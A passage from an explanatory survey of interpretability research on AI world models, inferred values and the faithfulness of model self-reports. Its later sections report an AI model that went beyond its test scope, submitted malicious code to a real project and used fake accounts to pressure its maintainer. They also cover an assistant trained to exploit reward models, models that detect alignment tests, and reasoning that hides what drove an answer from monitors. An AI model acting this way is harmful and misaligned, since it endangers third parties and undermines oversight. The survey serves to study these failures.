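| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probes' directions did far better than random directions of similar size, though these also worked surprisingly often. In the examples shown, the decoded plan also changed to the long route, so the edits seem to alter the plan and not just the next step.

An edit can fail because the network stores the same fact in two places and the probe reads the copy that the network doesn't use. To prevent this, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues suggest hiding random parts of the activations while training the probe, so that it has to use every copy (*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, 2022).

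### How the Sokoban agent extends its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another agent of the same design and found they could read its plan without a probe. Of its 96 channels, 59 represent parts of future routes. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box right from there. If two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second move until the first box has passed.

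Because the plan is visible in individual channels, the researchers could examine the weights that build it. The agent works roughly as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets, which gives each route a start and an end.
2. Small patterns of weights, applied at every square, extend the routes. A mark for "right" spreads to the next square on the right when the route starts from a box, and to the next square on the left when it leads back from a target. Weaker patterns let a route turn, so it tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.
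3. Walls and other obstacles put negative values in the channels. These stop a route, and they can also spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for an alternative.
4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

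They also checked that the agent depends on these channels. Erasing the information that the 59 route channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Separately, they edited the channels to change the agent's chosen action. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the channels for box movements and 53.2% with those for the agent's own movements. Edits based on earlier probes worked in 82.5% and 20.7% of cases, respectively. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

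Based on this explanation, the researchers multiplied the agent's route-extending weights by 1.4. The agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

This is the most complete account of a learned planner in any of these games, although 21 channels still have no clear interpretation. It also shows how hard it could be to examine a world model and a planner separately. The weights that extend a route also encode where a push will move a box, so they contain part of the world model and carry out part of the planning. The agent usually takes short routes because they connect to the box sooner, not because it stores a preference for them as a number. Taufeeque and colleagues could use this to make the agent take a longer route.

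### Planning a rhyme

Some language models choose words well before they write them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Before the model began the second line, its activations already contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", the new line ended in "green".

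The model therefore adjusted the middle of the line to reach the planned word. This is good causal evidence of a plan, though the plan is much shorter than those in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues also note that this kind of explanation holds only for the prompt studied, whereas one based on weights applies to every input.

Language models may also override their own intermediate results. Sandmann and colleagues cite research in which the middle layers contained the right answer but later layers replaced it, either because the prompt included false examples or the model deferred to the user.

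### Accurate predictions from a wrong map

A network can predict well without having a coherent world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks passed the usual tests for having learned the city's map, since they almost always proposed legal turns and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations.

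Vafa and colleagues added two tests of consistency. The first checks whether a network accepts the same continuations for two journeys that have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The second checks whether, when two journeys have reached different intersections, the network recognises continuations that are possible from only one of them. The networks did poorly on at least one of these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted the routes a network produced, and found that it contained streets that don't exist, some of which passed over others. For a network trained on shortest routes, detours at about 1% of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly 100% to below 70%.

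Networks trained on random journeys handled detours much better, probably because their training data covered more of the city. The same tests gave a similar result for Othello, where a network trained on random games had a coherent model of the board and one trained on championship games did not. The success with Othello-GPT may therefore be due in large part to its training on 20 million random games.

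In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could learn physical laws from planetary orbits. Their transformer predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the force on a planet and searched for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to both masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The recovered formulas were wrong and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. This test shows which concepts a network readily reuses, so it could miss a law that the network represents but doesn't apply to the new task. The simpler explanation is that the network predicted orbits with a collection of shortcuts.

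### Recovering probabilities from an agent's choices

The taxi networks were good at a narrow task, whereas the theorem in *General agents contain world models* applies to agents that can pursue many different goals. It makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes.
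- The agent sees the current state, has at least two actions, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest one.
- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, it achieves at least 90% of what an ideal agent could.

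The proof gives a procedure for recovering any one of these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sticks, and we want to know the probability that a push opens it:

1. We give the robot a choice of two goals. Both involve returning to the closed door and pushing it, for a total of ten pushes. The first goal requires the door to open at most k times, and the second requires it to open more than k times.
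2. Each goal begins with a different action, so the robot's first action reveals which goal it has chosen.
3. We repeat this with larger and larger values of k until the robot switches from the second goal to the first. The value of k at the switch, divided by ten, is our estimate.

If the door opens on 30% of pushes, the chance of more than two openings is 62%, so with k = 2 an ideal robot chooses the second goal. With k = 3, the chance of at most three openings is 65%, so it switches to the first goal. We therefore estimate the probability as 3/10, although any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch. Using more pushes narrows this range but also makes the goal deeper.

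For an agent that meets the assumptions, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.02 when n = 1,001. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.005, five times P. The theorem also requires goals with several steps, because an agent can be perfect at choosing immediate outcomes without anyone being able to infer the probabilities from its choices.

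No real agent is likely to do well on every goal, so *General agents contain world models* also tests agents that failed completely at some goals, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. This is encouraging, but the environment is tiny compared with a city.

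*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and can't see the full state, provided δ is below 0.5. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough.

The theorem doesn't show where in the network the model is stored or whether the agent plans with it. An agent that looked up the right action for every goal and history in a table would also satisfy the theorem without planning.

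The theorem also does not reveal the agent's own concepts. The procedure recovers probabilities for the states named in the goals, so whoever writes the goals chooses the concepts. For example, the extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can then succeed by choosing the more likely goal and moving at random, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, a perfect agent would not need to know the underlying world.

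In the vault example, the owner would therefore need an agent that pursues goals about the diamond itself. If the agent took "the diamond is safe" to mean "the camera shows the diamond", its choices would reveal an accurate model of the footage, which the owner would mistake for a model of the room.

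## Recovering what an agent values

Recovering a world model from an agent's choices requires knowing its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes the environment is known and infers the goals.

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action. Its policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. A factor of γ^t again discounts a reward that arrives t steps later, and the discounted total is a utility function over whole sequences of events. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Given a policy and a description of the environment, they looked for a reward function that makes the policy optimal.

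Many reward functions always fit an agent's behaviour. If every reward is zero, for example, every policy is equally good, so the zero function fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore preferred the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule excludes the zero function, but it is the researchers' own assumption and the behaviour doesn't support it.

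### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Some changes to a reward function never affect which policy is best. The best-known is potential shaping. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends, and replace the reward with

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole course of events, the amount added on arriving in a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward of every plan from that state changes by this same amount, so the best plan stays the best.

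Suppose a robot goes from the hall to the kitchen and from there to its charger, with γ = 0.9. One reward function gives 10 for reaching the charger and 0 otherwise, so the trip is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. A second reward function adds shaping, with Φ equal to 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Entering the kitchen then earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and going on to the charger earns 10 − 5 = 5, so the trip is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. The second function gives the robot no reason to linger in the kitchen, because each extra step there earns −0.5, but someone who recovered this function might conclude that the robot values being there.

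Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined even when there is an unlimited amount of it:

| Evidence | What it can't determine |
|---|---|
| Every action that is optimal, in every state | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal |
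| Choices by an agent that errs less often when errors cost more | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible results |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for events that can't happen |
| Perfect comparisons between any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards, sometimes more, and rewards for events that can't happen |

A judge's mistakes can help show how strongly they prefer one course of events to another. A perfect judge's choices reveal only the order of their preferences. If the judge is noisy, choosing one option 99% of the time indicates a larger difference in value than choosing it 60% of the time. This inference works only if the mistakes follow the formula the researcher assumes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's mistakes rarely do.

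The remaining ambiguity is often harmless if the aim is to reproduce good behaviour in the same environment, but it matters when the environment changes. Suppose a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability. A reward of 4 for red and 0 for green averages 2, and so does 0 for red and 4 for green, so the agent's use of the button can't show which light it prefers. If someone rewires the button to give red 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 3.6 under the first reward function and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly could imply anything about actions whose results have changed. An owner therefore may not be able to rely on such a function to predict what an agent will do in an unfamiliar situation. Watching the agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity, as long as the agent acts optimally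 or errs in a known way.

### Separating the planner from the reward

People don't act optimally, and a trained network may not either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an agent whose degree of rationality is unknown. They describe it with a reward function R and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both p and R from it.

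Take an agent that can either guard a diamond or sell it, and always guards it. At least three descriptions fit:

| Agent | Reward for guarding | Reward for selling | How the planner chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with R | 1 | 0 | Highest reward | Guard |
| Anti-rational, with −R | −1 | 0 | Lowest reward | Guard |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Always guards | Guard |

To give these agents what they value, someone would guard the diamond for the rational agent and sell it for the anti-rational one. The agent without preferences would gain nothing either way. More observation would not help, because the anti-rational agent reverses both the rewards and the rule for choosing, so it behaves exactly like the rational agent in every environment. A planner that ignores rewards can also produce any policy, so any behaviour is compatible with any reward function.

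An assistant that doesn't know the reward function can't guarantee a small loss by choosing a cautious policy. For any policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could incur.

Learning theory has many results of this kind, and a preference for simple explanations usually gets around them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails here. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

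1. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour yield the policy in one short step, when a program applies the planner to the reward function. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. A program can store the policy, give a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action, and add a planner that picks the highest immediate reward.
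3. Turning a sensible pair into its anti-rational counterpart takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't tell a person's values from their exact opposite.
4. A sensible pair probably contains a good deal of information that the policy lacks, because it must specify how far each choice was a mistake. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

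Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are complex, and their support for this is mostly qualitative. They point out that cultures differ in what they consider rational, and that people sometimes change their minds about whether their own choices were rational. The rest of the argument holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true answer has the shortest program, but they would need to know the answer already.

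Yet people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and a few of them might be enough to infer the rest from data. They mention a promising method, which starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors and then adapts it to an agent's systematic mistakes.

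Another fair objection is that the theorem allows any planner, including ones that nobody would take seriously. Psychologists know enough about how people decide to rule out most of the absurd planners, so the objection seems a good one when the agent is a person. It is weaker for a network, which may choose in a way unlike anything psychologists have studied.

Researchers can look inside a network, however. They might find that an agent follows a stored rule and never compares outcomes, which would identify it as an agent without preferences. It is harder to settle whether an agent is rational or anti-rational. A network that computes a score for each action and picks the lowest is anti-rational if we call the score a reward, but perfectly rational if we call it a cost.

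### Utilities fitted to a language model's choices

Researchers can also present choices to a language model directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and tested 23 models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

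They fitted these counts with a random-utility model, in which the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next. For outcome x, it follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = F( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where F(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time. If they differ by 3, it chooses x 98% of the time.

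The fit can be poor. If a model consistently chose a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a holiday and a holiday over a parrot, no set of average utilities could predict all three choices. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often such cycles occurred, how decisively models chose across different versions of a question, and how well the fitted utilities matched the models' choices. Larger models did better on all three measures, and for the largest, less than 1% of the sampled triples were cycles. The fitted utilities also included rankings the developers would not have wanted, such as some models valuing themselves above humans. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. In one experiment, they changed a model's utilities to match those of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias in new scenarios too.

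We would expect a model with values to choose coherently, but a model that reproduced the opinions of one imagined person would too, just as a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own. A fitted utility function summarises the choices without showing what produced them.

The format of the questions matters as well. *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs* (2025) warns that recent models can be very sensitive to a prompt's wording and to the order in which it lists the options. Asking each question in both orders removes the average effect of order but also hides that effect, because a model that always answers "A" then looks indifferent between all outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under new phrasing, different capitalisation and translation into seven languages.

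Those checks did not vary the task the model was doing when it chose. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task. They collected 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes from each model. The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks (average correlation 0.96), because in every task the models ranked a cure for Alzheimer's disease far above a nuclear war. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

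The exchange rates between outcomes varied more. If one outcome has twice the utility of another, measured from "no change", the model in effect trades one of the first for two of the second. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay, for two regions when it was a video script, and for none in the other settings.

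Comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest somewhat exaggerates the spread, since random error alone would produce some difference. But a separate test on countries suggests that random error isn't the main explanation. Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B questions such as which of two countries has better "vibes". Changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing how randomly the model picks its words. It seems safe to say that a model ranks saving lives above receiving money, but not to quote how many dollars it thinks a life is worth.

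*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) also examines dollar values. It tests whether a single dollar value for each item could explain a model's choices between items at listed prices. If a lamp is worth $50 to the model and a vase $30, it should choose the lamp at $35 over the vase at $20, since the lamp leaves a gain of $15 and the vase only $10. The test is lenient because it allows the values to be anything, but the models' judgments were still inconsistent.

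A separate question is whether these utilities affect anything besides answers to preference questions. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. One version used an outcome the model had ranked high, such as saving the lives of a favoured group, and the other used an outcome it had ranked low.

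If the rankings motivated the models, promising them high-ranked outcomes should have produced better work. Judges who couldn't see the promise preferred that work 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since their work after an appeal to make a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt. Their work did get worse when the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised nothing.

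This is good evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motives, but it doesn't show that the utilities have no effect on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused. Donation advice and refusals are also choices about what to favour, so they are closer to the original questions than translation quality is.

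### Looking for goals inside the network

Mini and colleagues studied an agent whose behaviour in the training mazes could not have shown whether it was pursuing the cheese or the top-right corner. The two were always close together in those mazes, so a reward for either would have fitted the behaviour about equally well.

The edit that redirected this agent can be described as changing its goal, as it often is, or equally well as changing its belief about where the cheese is. An agent that still wanted cheese but represented it as being somewhere else would move in the same way. Changing the goal in the stricter sense would mean making the agent pursue a different kind of object while it still represented the cheese correctly. The experiment showed that a person can at least partly redirect the agent without rebuilding its ability to find a route.

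Language models' goals are harder to identify. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) built a test case by deliberately giving an assistant a goal. Companies often train assistants with a reward model, a second network that scores replies in place of human judges. The researchers taught the assistant about supposed flaws in such reward models, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them. The assistant also exploited flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits. It behaved as though its goal was to get high scores from reward models.

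Four teams then investigated the assistant without knowing what the researchers had done, and three of them found the hidden goal. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, along with unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed, but it could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. These results are encouraging, but they are limited evidence that goals can be read from activations, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws that the assistant exploited. A goal that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

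Mazeika and colleagues also report that language models have internal representations of utility that they use to rank outcomes and make choices. If the rankings change with the task, a representation fitted in one setting may not be the one that guides choices in another. As with other probes, it is also unclear whether the network uses what the probe reads. If editing the representation changed how a model behaved on a long task, and not only its answers to paired questions, that would be much stronger evidence that the representation encodes a value.

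Searching for a network's utility function also assumes that it has only one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a network as a combination of subagents. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and its utility for an outcome is the log of the probability it assigns to that outcome. They use the log because language models are trained to raise the log probability of their data. They combine the subagents by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

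Lee and colleagues prove that two subagents with different distributions can't both gain by combining in this way when there are only two possible outcomes, but that all subagents can gain when there are three or more. This theory describes how subagents could coexist, but a real network's outputs alone are not enough to identify them. For example, a network that gives two outcomes a 50% chance each could consist of two subagents that each assign 50% to both outcomes, or of one that assigns them 80% and 20% and another that assigns them 20% and 80%. With equal weights, the second pair's geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 for each outcome, which rescales to 50%.

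### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A model's stated values and its actions can imply different utility functions. Researchers got a detailed case in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

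In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. One possible explanation was therefore that the model mistakenly believed they were, and that nothing was wrong with its values.

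The technical report on the investigation, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tests that explanation. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then did one of two things with each edited summary:

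- They let the model carry on with its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access produced the results of its actions.
- They asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

With about four additions of evidence about who would suffer, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. The explicit instruction thus reduced attacks far more than the evidence did.

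Six of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap depends on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. The table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

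| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures support different conclusions. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its written reasoning, so it might attack if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore come from better values or from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also unclear, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

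Mythos 5's attacks and answers fit three different explanations, which makes them a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Mythos 5 may value finishing its task more than avoiding harm, in which case its answers only show that it knows what harm is. It may value avoiding harm but have a planner that seldom uses that value in the middle of a long and difficult task. Or it may have treated the maintainer as simulated while it worked and as real when someone asked, in which case only its beliefs changed, not its values.

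Järviniemi and colleagues favour the explanation that the model's drive to complete tasks biases its reasoning. Mythos 5's bad arguments about whether the maintainer was real always supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They also suggest that training to behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check this. Their evidence consists of what the models did and wrote. Measuring whether Mythos 5 internally represented the maintainer as a real person when it submitted the code would help to distinguish a false belief from a disregard for harm.

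## Asking the model, and why its reports can be unfaithful

Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning while it worked, and investigators could also question it. Asking a language model is the easiest way to find out what it represents, since this requires no probe and the answer comes in words people understand. But the answer is itself an output of the model, and training doesn't necessarily make it match the computation it describes.

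### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To check whether it is faithful, researchers need to know of something that affected the answer, so they introduce it themselves. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

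Miles Turpin and colleagues began this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, the prompt contained worked examples whose correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to pick (A) on a new question, but their explanations argued from the subject matter and didn't mention the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) notes that further training on the outcome alone did not raise this rate above 28%. Such training rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the reasoning mentions the hint.

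These tests cover only the influences that someone thought to plant. They may also make written reasoning look less faithful than it is on harder tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but a long calculation may force it to write intermediate results that a reader can check.

Reasoning can also mention the relevant issue but handle it badly. Mythos 5 did discuss whether its targets were real people, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that its invalid arguments could make monitoring harder. A reader of such reasoning sees a model that appears to believe nobody will be hurt. UK AISI has been tracking how easily a monitor could catch a misbehaving model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

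### Why a report can be wrong

When an explanation leaves out a hint, we cannot tell why from the omission alone. The part of the network that produces the explanation may have no access to the state it should describe. The model may imitate how people explain such things. Its training may have rewarded answers that please the reader. The model may also represent the truth and conceal it.

A model that lacks access to its own computation often also imitates human explanations. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as people do when they explain addition. It had no motive to hide anything, so training it to be more sincere would not obviously have helped.

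The causes call for different remedies, so it is useful to know what would distinguish them:

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| No access | Reports stay wrong on new cases even after training with correct labels |
| Imitation of human explanations | The report stays the same when researchers change the computation |
| Reward for pleasing answers | The report changes with what the listener seems to want |
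| Deliberate concealment | The truth comes out in settings where the model has no reason to hide it, or has not learned to |

None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a model that conceals something may also tell each listener what they want to hear.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

If a model has access to its own states, it should be able to report things about itself that an equally well-informed outsider can't. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024) by fine-tuning one model to predict properties of its own answers, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option, and a second model to predict the first one's answers from records of its behaviour. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did. However, the advantage appeared only on simple tasks, and a model could get it by silently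 working out its answer and describing that, without any wider knowledge of itself.

Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' access to their internal states more directly. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a concept, added them to a model's activations in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an inserted thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when it was inserted at the best layer and strength. The model almost never reported a concept when none had been inserted.

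With rates like these, a positive report is strong evidence of an insertion, but silence is only weak evidence against one. Suppose a concept is inserted in half of all trials, and the model notices 20% of these insertions and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other trials. When it reports an insertion, it is right about 95% of the time (0.20 / 0.21). When it reports nothing, the chance that a concept was inserted falls only from 50% to about 45% (0.80 / 1.79).

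### Decoders that answer questions about activations

Researchers can train a second network to describe a model's activations in words, rather than rely on whatever access the model itself has to them. *LatentQA* (2024) does this with a decoder, a copy of the language model that receives recorded activations and a question in English. For example, the decoder might receive activations from a model told to talk like a pirate, along with a question about how that model will speak. *Activation Oracles* (2026) trains such decoders on a wider range of tasks.

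The correct answers in such training come largely from the text that produced the activations. A decoder could therefore learn to infer roughly what the text was and answer as a reader would, which would make it another human simulator.

Natural language autoencoders, Anthropic's tool for describing Claude's activations, need no labelled answers. Training uses three copies of the same model:

1. The first copy stays unchanged. It reads ordinary text, and researchers record a vector, or list, of its activations at one point.
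2. The second copy receives the vector and writes a description of it.
3. The third copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector.

Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a worse reconstruction.

This could produce a code that people would misread, as could the most popular idea in the Alignment Research Center's contest. The description could also restate the input, from which the third copy could recompute much of the vector. Descriptions sometimes contain invented details. One included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. People can catch an invented quotation by looking at the text, but they can't catch an invented thought that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions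 and try to confirm them by other methods.

Some results do have outside confirmation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. In another test, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The auditor had no access to the training data that had created the motive. It usually failed, but it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other tools for examining activations. The method also takes too much computation to use on every word of a long conversation, because each vector requires a description hundreds of words or word pieces long.

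### Words that a model is disposed to say

Another method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, does not train a decoder. People can usually describe their conscious thoughts when asked, so Anthropic looked for states in Claude that could influence what it might say later. The paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), takes no position on whether Claude has experiences.

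The lens measures how a small change to the activations h at one layer and position t would affect the final layer, both at that position and at every later position t′. It averages this effect over positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

The result is a table of numbers for each layer. To read a particular h, the researcher computes

softmax(W · norm(J·h)),

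where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each word or word piece, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words form the reading.

Averaging over prompts separates a general disposition from an effect specific to one prompt. Suppose strengthening some direction raises the score of "fake" by 3 in a prompt about paintings and lowers it by 3 in a recipe. The average is zero, so the lens does not connect that direction with the word. If the score rises by 2 in both prompts, the average is 2, and the lens connects them.

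When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being told to introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the reply. It also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. When the researchers suppressed the states that the lens identifies, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write out. This is good evidence that the model uses these states.

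Because nobody supplies answers, the lens can't learn to give the ones a judge would prefer. But it finds only concepts that match a single word or word piece, unless researchers extend it, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It also misses most of what the model represents. The lens detects what the model is disposed to say, which isn't necessarily what the model believes is true. For example, "fake" might appear because the model has concluded that a scene is staged or because it is considering the possibility.

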